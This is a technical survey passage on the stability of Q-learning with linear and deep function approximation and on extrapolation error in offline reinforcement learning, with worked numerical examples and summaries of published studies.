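| Penalty η | Average update, up to a constant factor | Resting point | Estimate for action 2 in state 2 (true value 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.08w | None; *w* grows forever | None |
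| 0.1 | 1 − 0.02w | 50 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 1 − 0.12w | 8.3 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.42w | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 1 − 1.92w | 0.52 | 2.1 |

Any penalty above 0.08 stops the growth. The estimates are far too high just above this threshold and approach zero as the penalty increases. A penalty of about 0.15 would give the best fit, but finding it requires knowing the true values. The greedy policy is optimal in every stable row because any positive weight ranks the actions correctly.

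In other problems the bias changes the policy. Lim and colleagues' solution satisfies the ordinary projected Bellman equation with both the rewards and the discount factor divided by 1 + η. Rescaling the rewards does not change the greedy policy, but lowering the discount factor gives later rewards less weight. In the machine example, γ is 0.5, and a penalty of η = 2 reduces the effective discount factor to 1/6. Even when the Q-values are stored in a table, the greedy policy then runs a worn machine forever, which halves the discounted reward. This happens for every η above 1.5.

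Lim and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 if η is large enough, the features are nonnegative and orthogonal, and the regularised equation has a solution. They prove that a solution exists if η is above a second threshold. The penalty required for convergence depends on how much more often a greedy policy could use a state and action than the data do. If the data follow the long-run frequencies of a behaviour policy whose rarest action has probability *p*, the condition reduces to:

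γ/(1 + η) < 2p/(1 + p)

With two equally likely actions, the effective discount factor has to be below 0.67, and with ten, below 0.18, whatever the original γ. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a weaker penalty may work. But a user who relies on the theorem may end up solving a problem with a much shorter horizon.

Lim and colleagues tested the method with η = 2 on the two-state example and on a seven-state star. In the two-state example it converged faster than Greedy-GQ, coupled Q-learning (another method with two sets of weights) and a regularised target-network method. On the star it converged faster than the first two but slower than the target-network method. These tests confirm that the method is stable, but they can't reveal the bias from pulling the weights towards zero, because all rewards in both problems are zero and so the correct weights are zero too.

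The target-network method comes from Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*. It computes targets from a second set of weights *v*, which slowly follows *w*, and its penalty acts on the weights themselves:

w ← w + α [r + γ max_b v · φ(s′, b) − w · φ(s, a)] φ(s, a) − αηw

While *v* is almost constant, *w* solves a regression with nearly fixed targets, and the penalty limits how far the solution can exceed *v*. In the two-state example with equal frequencies and γ = 0.9, a complete fit multiplies the weight by 2.7/(2.5 + η), so the weight shrinks for any η above 0.2. The convergence proof also uses two projections that keep *w* and *v* bounded. Lim and colleagues left both out of their tests for practical reasons.

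Chen and colleagues object that this method, too, solves a problem with a much smaller discount factor. In a table, if an entry receives a fraction *d* of the updates, the penalty multiplies its reward and its discount factor by *d*/(*d* + η). With *d* = η = 0.1, it halves both. Entries updated less often shrink more, so the distortion also depends on the behaviour policy.

### A target network with truncated values

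Chen and colleagues keep the original discount factor and limit the targets instead. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). Their algorithm freezes the target weights *v* and replaces any target-network value outside the range from −1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ) with the nearest limit. It then fits *w* for *K* steps, copies *w* into *v* and repeats:

w ← w + α [r + γ max_b ⌈v · φ(s′, b)⌉ − w · φ(s, a)] φ(s, a)

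The brackets ⌈ ⌉ stand for this truncation. Only the values at next states the agent visits need truncating, so the extra computation is small.

Frozen weights alone prevent divergence on Baird's star, as described earlier, but not on the one-weight problem with rewards, where each complete fit changes *w* to 1 + 1.08*w* and the weight grows forever. Truncation stops this growth because bounded targets have a bounded best fit. With unscaled rewards, the truncation limit is 40, and direct calculation gives a fixed point at *w* ≈ 12.3. The greedy policy there is optimal, although the estimated value of action 1 in state 1 is 12.3 and the true value is 35.2.

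Chen and colleagues prove that after *T* refreshes, the expected largest error of the truncated values is at most the sum of four terms. The first is the initial error, which shrinks by a factor of γ per refresh. The second comes from stopping each fit early and shrinks geometrically with *K*. The third comes from sampling noise and is roughly proportional to the square root of the step size. The fourth, which more data can't remove, is *E*/(1 − γ), where *E* is the largest error that can arise from fitting and truncating one Bellman update of a representable value function within the truncation limits. When the features are equivalent to a table, *E* is zero and the values approach Q∗, a guarantee the regularised methods lack.

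With cruder features, the last term can make the bound useless. In the one-weight problem, direct calculation gives an *E* of 14.4, so the bound allows an error of 144. Truncation alone keeps the estimates between −40 and 40, so the error cannot exceed 80. With rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem improves on the limit from truncation only if *E* is below 2.

The proof also requires a very small step size α. At γ = 0.99, α can't exceed about 1/1,300,000, even with the most favourable features. The main theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action, though Chen and colleagues say it extends to policies that change when the target network does, provided those policies keep exploring.

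### Several Bellman updates before each fit

Applying the Bellman update *n* times before each fit shrinks the largest error by a factor of γⁿ, while the fit can enlarge it only once. For large enough *n*, the shrinkage outweighs the enlargement for any linearly independent features, provided the data cover every state and action. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* bases an algorithm called multi Q-learning on this observation.

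The algorithm keeps the usual linear update but looks *n* steps further ahead to compute the target. From the next state, it simulates every sequence of *n* actions, adds the discounted rewards to the discounted learned estimate at the end, and uses the highest total. With independent samples from a fixed distribution and suitable step sizes, the weights converge to a unique solution once *n* is large enough. As *n* grows, this solution approaches the best fit to Q∗ because the learned estimate is discounted more heavily.

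More lookahead doesn't always help at first. Direct calculation for the one-weight problem with rewards, at γ = 0.9, gives the following results for complete fits:

| Bellman updates per fit (*n*) | Factor multiplying a positive weight | Resting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | None |
| 2 | 1.17 | None |
| 3 | 1.05 | None |
| 4 | 0.94 | 77.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 14.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 13.7 |

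With two updates, the weight grows faster than with one, because the agent can move from state 1 to the higher estimates in state 2 before the program reads off a value. Four updates make the method stable, but its answer is still more than five times the best fit.

The paper reports that *n* = 4 was necessary and sufficient for convergence on both the two-state example and the six-state star. "Necessary" seems too strong for the two-state example, because at γ = 0.9 two Bellman updates followed by a complete fit shrink the weight to 0.97 of its previous value. With the paper's step size of 0.01, the weight would take about 1,000 updates to halve at *n* = 2 and about 130 at *n* = 4, so *n* = 2 may have been converging too slowly to notice during the run. The theorem guarantees convergence in this example only from *n* = 12.

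The experiments also included three standard control tasks, with an ε-greedy policy and five runs per setting. On Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, ordinary Q-learning with 16 features failed, while multi Q-learning succeeded with *n* = 2 or more. Lookahead also made performance better and steadier on Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm. Every setting, including ordinary Q-learning, solved Mountain Car. The theorem does not cover these runs, because it assumes a fixed data distribution and the behaviour policy kept changing.

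The main drawback is that the search grows exponentially with *n*. At γ = 0.99, the two-state example would need *n* = 19, so with two actions per state, each update would search about 520,000 action sequences. The program also needs a simulator or a learned model to try actions that the agent didn't take.

When transitions are random, the algorithm as described would also set its targets too high on average, although the proof treats them as unbiased. The error arises because the algorithm takes the maximum over one simulated result per action. Suppose two actions each earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both are worth 0.5, but if each is simulated once, the higher result averages 0.75. Averaging several simulations of each action before taking the maximum would reduce this error but take even more computation.

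### Stable weights and the greedy policy

Most of these methods also fail on the earlier one-state problem, where Q-learning learned a bad policy. The problem's two actions have features 1 and 1.1, so with any positive weight the agent chooses the second, which gives no reward.

Direct calculation shows that the residual gradient method converges to a weight of 0.89. Greedy-GQ converges to 0.95, and so does a truncated target network when it fits the weights completely. Regularised Q-learning with η = 2 converges to 0.18. Unlimited lookahead gives 1.40, the best fit to the true values of 2 and 1. All five methods lead to the worse policy because their weights are positive.

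A guarantee about the policy requires a bound on the largest error in the values. Only averaging and truncation provide a bound that shrinks to zero as the approximation improves. The table lists the conditions for each method.

| Method | Guarantee | Extra requirement | Solution reached | Guarantee for the greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual gradient | Descends a fixed error | Two independent next states if transitions are random | A stationary point of the mean squared error, possibly poor | None |
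| Averagers | Converge under fixed exploration | Nonnegative averaging weights; no extrapolation | Near Q∗ if averaging barely changes Q∗ | Loss of at most 2*e*/(1 − γ)² after complete fits |
| Wang's compression and reconstruction | Converges from one long run | Nonnegative features and a suitable averaging rule | Near Q∗ under the same condition | The same bound, at the limit |
| Greedy-GQ | Converges to stationary points | A second set of weights and a second step size | A stationary point of the projected error, possibly poor | None |
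| Target network with penalty and projections | Converges | Two projections and limits on the features | Biased, as if γ were smaller | None for the original γ |
| Regularised Q-learning | Converges if a solution exists | A large enough penalty; nonnegative, orthogonal features | The solution for discount factor γ/(1 + η) | None for the original γ |
| Target network with truncation | Bounded expected error | Very small steps and long fits between refreshes | Within *E*/(1 − γ) of Q∗, plus sampling error | Only through this bound, which may be too loose to help |
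| Multi Q-learning | Converges for large enough *n* | A simulator or model, and an exponential search | Approaches the best fit to Q∗ as *n* grows | None |

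## What happens with deep neural networks

Most of the guarantees so far assume an approximator that is linear in its weights. A deep neural network learns features, so its values depend nonlinearly on its weights, and even on-policy TD(0) can diverge with nonlinear approximation. Yet deep Q-learning, which combines all three ingredients of the deadly triad, has learned to play video games and control robots. In experiments, its values have rarely grown without limit, but they have often temporarily become larger than any possible return.

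### A spiral of value functions

The spiral approximator in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 article shows how TD(0) can diverge on on-policy data. A version of their example has three states in a ring. At each step the system either stays where it is or moves to the next state, with equal probability, and all rewards are zero. One weight θ determines all three values:

V₁ = e^(cθ) cos θ

V₂ = e^(cθ) cos(θ + 120°)

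V₃ = e^(cθ) cos(θ + 240°)

Here *c* is a small positive constant, and θ is in radians in the exponent. As coordinates of a point, the three values trace a slowly widening spiral as θ increases. The correct values are all zero, at the centre of the spiral, which the point approaches as θ decreases.

The average of cos θ and cos(θ + 120°) is half of cos(θ + 60°). The targets are therefore γ/2 times the size of the current values and a sixth of a turn ahead of them. With one weight, the program can only move the values forwards or backwards along the spiral, not straight towards the targets. Because the spiral is nearly a circle, moving backwards hardly brings the values closer to the centre, while moving forwards reduces the angle to the targets. The update therefore increases θ. The values grow slightly and the targets move ahead by the same angle, so the next update increases θ again.

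Direct calculation shows that at γ = 0.9, the average update increases θ whenever *c* is below about 0.5. With *c* = 0.1, the values grow by 87% with each turn of the spiral. If a program instead searched the whole spiral for the best fit, it would jump to an inner turn, and the values would shrink by at least 40% per round. On Baird's star, too, the values diverge with small steps but converge when each round computes a complete fit.

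Nobody would choose this approximator for a real problem, but it shows that TD(0) with a nonlinear approximator can diverge even when the data is on-policy.

### DQN's replay buffer and target network

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN in 2013 and trained it to play Atari games from screen pixels. DQN adds two techniques to Q-learning with a neural network.

The replay buffer stores past transitions, often the latest million, and the program learns from small random batches of them. Successive transitions resemble each other, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that random batches reduce the instability this causes. The buffer also lets the program keep correcting values in states that the agent has stopped visiting. But van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) that replay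 makes learning more off-policy, because the stored transitions come from older policies.

Fu and colleagues tested whether this mismatch does harm. They replayed the sequence of Q-functions from a training run and refitted each one with different data. Fitting to samples from the buffer gave a lower error on the current policy's own states than fitting to fresh samples from that policy. They attributed the benefit mainly to less overfitting and broader coverage of the states.

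The target network keeps an update from immediately moving its own target. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) recounts that DQN copies the current weights into the target network at intervals, whereas later actor-critic methods move the target network's weights gradually toward the current ones. In the two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence, so the convergence proofs for target networks add truncation or a penalty on the weights.

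Slower targets can also slow learning. Fu and colleagues replaced each target with a weighted average of the new target and the old value, giving the new target weight α. This weakens the contraction by raising its factor from γ to 1 − α + αγ, which is 0.999 when γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. In most of their experiments, networks learned fastest and ended with the best results when the targets were unmixed. Only their two smallest networks did slightly better with slower targets.

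### Soft divergence on Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues varied each ingredient of the triad separately. They trained DQN agents on 57 Atari games with four ways of computing the target, three choices for the number of rewards observed before bootstrapping, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the buffer. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times per game, for a total of about 57,000 runs of roughly 20 million frames each.

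The agents clipped every reward to lie between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. Van Hasselt and colleagues call estimates beyond this bound soft divergence, since the estimates may still come back down.

Ordinary Q-learning, which used its current weights both to choose the next action and to evaluate it, exceeded the limit in 61% of runs. Using a target network for both steps made this much rarer. Double Q-learning, which chooses the action with the current weights and evaluates it with the target network, exceeded the limit in about 10% of runs. It also reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. An inverse version, which chose the action with the target network and evaluated it with the current weights, exceeded the limit in 33% of runs. This version also reduces overestimation, but each update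 still immediately changes its own target. Both overestimation and this immediate feedback therefore contribute to the problem.

The other changes had these effects on ordinary Q-learning:

| Change | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 observed reward to 10 before bootstrapping | 94% | 21% |
| From small networks to larger ones | 53% | 67% |
| From uniform sampling to strong preference for transitions with large errors | 52% | 77% |

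Less bootstrapping and less distorted sampling both made learning more stable, as the theory of the triad suggests. Larger networks made it less stable. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought a more flexible network would behave more like a table.

Estimates often rose above a million and later returned below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding one learnable weight, *u*, to the two-state example, making the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). With *u* fixed at zero, this is the original example. When the program also learns *u*, the values first grow and then converge to zero.

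The growth corrects itself because it changes how the states share weights. Under equal updates, *u* changes at a rate proportional to w², so it rises quickly when the values are large, and the two values become more nearly equal as it rises. At γ = 0.9, direct calculation shows that *w* stops growing once *u* exceeds about 2.35, when the value of state 2 is 1.3 times that of state 1, down from twice. Starting from *w* = 1 and *u* = 0, the estimate for state 2 rises from 2 to about 11 before it falls. A deep network has far more weights that can change in this way, but the changes are not guaranteed to help.

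Runs with impossible values usually played poorly. Some with estimates around 1,000 still scored reasonably well, presumably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The larger networks scored best, even though they exceeded the limit more often under ordinary Q-learning.

Van Hasselt and colleagues report that no run produced unbounded values, meaning that none caused a numerical overflow. This is weak evidence that the values would always have stopped growing. The networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight moves by about the step size, here 0.0001, even when the error is enormous. Over the roughly 1.2 million updates in a run, no weight could have moved by more than a few hundred. By a rough calculation, networks of this size couldn't then have produced values anywhere near 10³⁸,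 where single-precision numbers overflow, so the rates of soft divergence are more informative.

### How one update moves other values

Larger networks might be less stable because they generalise differently. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, measure generalisation with the neural tangent kernel. For two state–action pairs *x* and *y*, it is

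K(x, y) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(y)

where ∇Q(x) lists how fast the value at *x* changes with each weight. If an update raises the value at *y*, the kernel gives the side effect at *x*. For small steps, the average update is

new values = old values + α K D (targets − old values)

The diagonal matrix *D* contains the frequency of each state-action pair in the data. Function approximation affects the update through *K*, the choice of data through *D*, and bootstrapping through the targets. For a table, the kernel *K* is the identity matrix, so each error changes only its own entry.

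The two-state environment, in which both states lead to state 2 without reward, shows what the off-diagonal entries do. Suppose the program updates both states equally often, and let the kernel have 1 and 4 on its diagonal and *k* in the two other places:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | *k* |
| State 2 | *k* | 4 |

With *k* = 2, this is the kernel of the original approximator with features 1 and 2. Take γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and suppose the values are 1 and 2. Both targets are 1.8, so the errors are 0.8 and −0.2. One average update then has these effects:

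| *k* | Change at state 1 | Change at state 2 | Long run, with small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.040 | −0.040 | Converges |
| 0.5 | +0.035 | −0.020 | Converges |
| 1.8 | +0.022 | +0.032 | Diverges |

With *k* = 1.8, the value of state 2 rises even though it was above its target. Its own error contributes 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8, but the error at state 1 contributes 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44. The larger value then raises both targets. For any *k* below 2, the approximator can represent every pair of values, so this failure, like the one on Baird's star, is not caused by a lack of capacity.

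Achiam and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction in the maximum norm if the steps are small enough and every row of the kernel satisfies

(1 + γ) × (sum of the off-diagonal entries, weighted by frequency) ≤ (1 − γ) × (diagonal entry, weighted by frequency)

The sum uses the absolute values of the entries. In the example, the first row requires *k* to be at most 0.053. At γ = 0.99 the limit would be 0.005. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, partly because it covers every environment with these frequencies. Direct calculation for this particular environment shows that the update is a contraction for *k* up to 0.21. Between 0.21 and 1.56 it still converges, though the largest error may rise along the way, and above 1.56 it diverges. Off-diagonal entries can therefore violate the condition while still being much too small to make the errors grow.

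In a real network, the kernel changes during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that kernel analysis normally relies on assumptions that don't fit reinforcement learning. Achiam and colleagues measured the kernel only at the start of training, on 1,000 state–action pairs from each of three simulated robots. The average ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal entries rose with the network's depth but had no clear relation to its width. The ratio was often highest for ReLU units, the usual kind, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

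They then built PreQN, an algorithm meant to cancel the side effects. For each batch, it computes the kernel and adjusts the errors so that each value moves towards its own target. On five simulated control tasks, PreQN used no target network and performed about as well overall as two standard methods, though worse on some tasks. With ReLU units, it still diverged occasionally. In further experiments, a lower learning rate stopped the divergence but made performance considerably worse. The correction applies only within each batch, so side effects on all other states remain.

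The measurements were better at predicting how closely updates would follow their targets than at predicting performance. Networks with sine units have small off-diagonal entries, and their updates in TD3, a standard method, aligned better with the targets. But TD3 generally performed worse with sine units than with ReLU units, though its settings had not been retuned for sine units.

### Why network size can help or hurt

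Fu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about network size. Their test problems had few enough states to compute Q∗ exactly, so they could compare the learned values with both Q∗ and the best fit to Q∗ that each network could represent. Small networks ended much further from Q∗ than their best fit did. Larger networks nearly closed this gap and earned higher returns.

In these experiments the program fitted the network to all the targets in each round, without sampling error, before computing new ones. A large network can fit almost any targets, so each round comes close to the exact Bellman update, which is a contraction. In van Hasselt and colleagues' study, ordinary Q-learning changed its targets after every small step, so the side effects of each step fed into the next targets. With double Q-learning, which evaluates actions with a target network, network size made little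 difference to stability. The two studies therefore needn't conflict, because capacity helps when the program fits its targets well before changing them but doesn't prevent interference when the targets change after every step.

The 0.9% divergence rate in Fu and colleagues' experiments also depends on how they defined divergence. They counted a run as divergent only if its largest value grew beyond ten times a reference value, so a run with values five times too high would not have counted. In an appendix, they argue that unbounded divergence is impossible with a linear approximator if the data cover every state and action. The two-state example contradicts this, since complete fits can diverge there even when the data cover both states equally. They assume that the fitting error stays below a fixed limit in every round, but in the example it grows with the weight.

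### Policy churn

A policy can keep changing even when the values stay bounded. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often the greedy action changes in agents trained on Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). In a version of DQN that uses double Q-learning, a single update on 32 transitions changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. In R2D2, a larger agent with a different design, the figure was about 6%.

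Few people in the field expected the greedy policy to change this quickly. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of DQN, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured rate is about 10% of states per update. A DQN agent performs about 10 million updates, so the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times during training. The changes continue after performance has levelled off. On Pong, where the final policy is arguably optimal, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update.

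This looks like the endless switching of the small linear examples, but Schaul and colleagues doubt that the cause is classic policy oscillation, which continues because the approximator can't represent the values of some policies accurately. Their networks should be able to represent any relevant value function reasonably well, and wider or deeper networks switched more. Young and Sutton's oscillating problem fits this reasoning, since their networks' performance fell with two hidden units but not with four.

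Control experiments by Schaul and colleagues provide stronger evidence that classic oscillation doesn't explain these changes in the greedy action. The researchers continued training partly trained agents on data from a fixed policy, with complete observed returns as the targets. The task was then ordinary regression, so a switch in the greedy policy could no longer change the data or the targets. Classic oscillation needs the resting point to move when the policy changes, and here it didn't, yet the greedy action kept changing at a similar rate. The rate dropped sharply only when the researchers froze most of the network and trained just a linear approximator on top.

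They suggest that churn comes from noisy updates to the network, each of which affects all states and actions. Small gaps between the values of different actions make switching easier, and churn fell substantially when they used an algorithm that widens these gaps. Switches between actions with identical effects made up less than half of the churn.

Much of the switching does no harm, for example in states where no action affects the score. It can even help by providing exploration, which is why agents often learned well with ε set to zero. When Schaul and colleagues kept ε at zero and also made the agent act with a rarely updated copy of the network, performance collapsed in most of the games shown. Counting policy switches is a poor way to detect problems in deep agents, because the same rate of switching can accompany near-optimal play or a policy that has stopped improving.

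### Training without a target network

Much of the work since 2024 has been on making the network itself more stable instead of slowing its targets. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced PQN, a form of deep Q-learning without a target network or a large replay buffer. It relies on layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides them by their standard deviation, separately for each input.

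They analyse whether a small displacement of the weights from a resting point shrinks, which requires the sum of two terms to be negative. One term reflects the match between the data and the policy under evaluation, and the other reflects the curvature of the network's values as functions of the weights. In the spiral with *c* = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, direct calculation gives −0.39 for the data term and +0.42 for the curvature term, as multiples of e^(2cθ), so the curvature outweighs the stabilising effect of on-policy data.

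In a wide enough network with LayerNorm, the curvature term becomes negligible. LayerNorm also limits the data term, because it keeps the length of every input's features φ to at most 1. Let **v** be a change in the last layer's weights, and let *a* = **v** · φ(next) and *b* = **v** · φ(current). The data term is the average of γab − b², which is at most γ²a²/4. Since *a* is at most the length of **v**, the limit in the simplest case is γ²/4 times the squared length of **v**, whatever data the program uses. A slightly stronger penalty on the last layer's weights makes the total negative.

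A penalty large enough to guarantee convergence can make the value estimates far too low. Suppose a single state gives a reward of 1 at every step, with a feature of length 1 and γ = 0.99. The true value is 100, but the required penalty is just above 0.245, and with it the estimate settles below 4. Gallici and colleagues recommend using the penalty sparingly for this reason, and they didn't need it outside Baird's counterexample. The theorem proves convergence for a strongly penalised method, while most of the successful runs used LayerNorm alone. Its analysis also takes the next action from a given policy, not from a maximum over actions.

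PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. With 400 million frames per game, it matched the median score of Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, in a small fraction of the computing time. Removing LayerNorm made performance significantly worse. Adding a buffer of a million transitions left final performance the same but made training take about six times as long.

Besides normalising the network, PQN stabilised these runs by weakening off-policy learning and bootstrapping. It collects data from many copies of the environment at once under its current policy, so the data are closer to on-policy than a replay buffer's. It also mixes observed rewards over several steps into its targets, and this worked much better than one-step targets. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports that normalisation mattered less for its on-policy method than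 it does for off-policy methods that bootstrap.

### Classifying values instead of regressing them

Another recent change replaces the squared error with a classification loss. The designer divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The estimated value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) describes a popular version, HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over several neighbouring bins. According to that paper, Farebrother and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of loss improves both performance and scaling.

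*XQC* (2025) offers one explanation. With the squared error, the gradient with respect to the network's output is proportional to the error, so a badly wrong target produces a very large gradient. With the classification loss, this gradient is the difference between two sets of probabilities, so its size is bounded.

The bins also keep the value estimates bounded, much as Chen and colleagues' truncated targets do, because an average of bin centres can't lie beyond the outermost bins. With bins from −100 to 100, the soft divergence that van Hasselt and colleagues measured would be impossible. But the values could still be badly wrong within that range, and the designer has to know the range in advance. In the branch-and-bound problem, where values span several orders of magnitude, the researchers had to space the bins by powers of two.

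### Errors that accumulate over long tasks

As unbounded growth in the estimates has become less of an obstacle, researchers have turned to bounded errors that build up over many steps. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps without discounting, and each estimate is 0.01 higher than the target computed from the next step's estimate. The estimate for the first state is then too high by 10, but the training loss would not reveal this, because the mean squared error between predictions and targets is only 0.0001.

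*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that deep Q-learning with one-step targets learned values with large errors on long tasks, and that larger networks or lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Targets that include several observed rewards reduce the number of times an error can pass from one estimate to another. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) evaluates blocks of *h* actions together, which reduces the factor that multiplies errors from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). At γ = 0.999 and *h* = 5, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 200.

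Longer targets bring back a different error if the recorded actions were poor, because they include the consequences of those actions. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets and penalises values that contradict what the agent achieved over longer stretches. It improved on both one-step and multi-step targets across several simulated robot tasks, although its penalties introduce a bias when the environment is random. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends the target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. The decision therefore depends on the critic, whose errors the method is meant to reduce.

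According to *TQL* (2026), larger value networks often perform worse, whereas larger networks usually help in supervised learning. In transformers, the architecture behind large language models, the paper traces the problem to a collapse of the attention mechanism that weighs their inputs, and it reports good scaling once it prevents the collapse. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still attributes instability partly to bootstrapping bias, which interacts with noise that changes the greedy action and a gradual loss of the network's ability to learn. None of this work proves in general that an ordinary deep Q-network will converge to good values.

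### How much a low divergence rate proves

The experiments show that combining the three ingredients does not usually make a deep network's values grow forever. Common design choices also change the risk a great deal. In one study, the rate of soft divergence ranged from 94% with plain one-step Q-learning to about 10% with double Q-learning, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the algorithm.

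Low rates of divergence also reflect selection. Schaul and colleagues mention a familiar rule of thumb of raising the learning rate to the largest value that doesn't make training explode. Developers discard settings that fail, so the agents in later papers use settings already tuned on the same kinds of games and simulators. How rarely these agents diverge is a poor estimate of the risk on a new problem, where the old settings may not suit the rewards, the discount factor or the data.

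The tests for divergence miss many serious errors. In an Atari-like game that gives one point every 100 steps, no state has a value above about 1.6 at γ = 0.99. An estimate of 50 would be some 30 times too high, but it would still count as stable because it is below the limit of 100. The experimenters could set this limit only because they clipped the rewards. On a problem with unclipped rewards of unknown size, even an estimate in the millions might not look suspicious.

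Games and simulators also let an agent test its mistaken estimates safely and quickly. If it overrates an action, it tends to take that action, observe the disappointing result and lower the estimate. Most of the agents in these experiments had millions of opportunities to do this. An agent has no such opportunity if it learns from a fixed dataset or if the overrated action is too dangerous to try.

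## Value functions learned from fixed data

In medicine and other fields where trial and error would be dangerous, a program often has to learn from records of what people did. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. Because the program can't try its actions, its mistakes can last throughout training.

The usual error starts with the maximum in the Q-learning target, which is taken over all actions at the next state, including actions that nobody took in the recorded data. The program estimates the values of these actions from those of recorded actions, and the resulting error is called extrapolation error. The maximum tends to select the actions whose values are most overestimated. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the target as the one that the recorded policy would produce plus an extrapolation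 term. Each update carries this term into the value estimates of the recorded actions, making them wrong too.

### A dose that nobody gave

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 1, 2 and 4 units. The patient's state never changes, and γ is 0.8. Dose 1 earns a reward of 1 and dose 2 earns 2, but dose 4 is toxic and earns −10. Doctors gave doses 1 and 2 equally often and never gave dose 4. The critic estimates the value of dose *d* with a straight line, *u* + *vd*.

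In the records, the reward rises with the dose, so the line slopes upwards and dose 4 gets the highest estimate. Call that estimate *M*. The targets for doses 1 and 2 are 1 + 0.8*M* and 2 + 0.8*M*, and the line through them reaches 4 + 0.8*M* at dose 4. If the program fits the line completely in every round, *M* settles at 20:

| Dose | In the records | True optimal value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
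| 1 | Yes | 9 | 17 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | No | −2 | 20 |

The greedy policy gives dose 4 every time and is worth −50, while always giving dose 2 is worth 10. The estimates for the recorded doses are also 8 too high, even though the records contain their exact rewards. Every prediction matches its target, so the training error is zero, and a million more records of doses 1 and 2 would not change the estimates. A single trial of dose 4 would help a great deal, because with one record of each dose, the best-fitting line slopes downwards and the agent switches to dose 1.

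With small steps instead of complete fits, the same critic diverges. Direct calculation with a step size of 0.1, updating both recorded doses together in each sweep, gives these estimates:

| Sweeps | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 15.3 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 66 | 104 | 181 |
| 20 | 2,230 | 3,500 | 6,050 |

If the program takes the maximum only over doses 1 and 2, it finds their correct values with either method. A looser restriction also allows actions close to recorded ones. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound on how much the value of such an action can differ from that of its recorded neighbour, though only for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width.

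### The self-excitation measure

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of growth self-excitation. It analyzes the growth using the neural tangent kernel, which Achiam and colleagues applied to deep Q-learning to measure how updating one estimate changes others. In the dose example, an update that raises the estimate for dose 1 by 2 units raises the estimate for dose 4 by 5. The target for dose 1 therefore rises by 0.8 × 5 = 4, which widens the gap between the target and the estimate by 2.

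For a whole dataset, they form the matrix

A = γG(X∗, X) − G(X, X)

Here *X* is the list of recorded states and actions, and *X∗* pairs each next state with its highest-valued action. *G* contains the kernel values for every pair of entries from the two lists. The self-excitation measure, or SEEM, is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. If it is positive, small updates make the errors grow. SEEM is about 4.15 in the dose example. When the maximum covers only recorded doses, the eigenvalues of *A* have a real part of −0.3 and the errors shrink.

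The theorem assumes that training has reached a stage where the preferred actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values have nearly stopped changing. Yue and colleagues saw this on D4RL, a standard collection of stored data from simulated robots. The preferred actions moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there as the Q-values grew. Why the network reaches this stage is still unknown.

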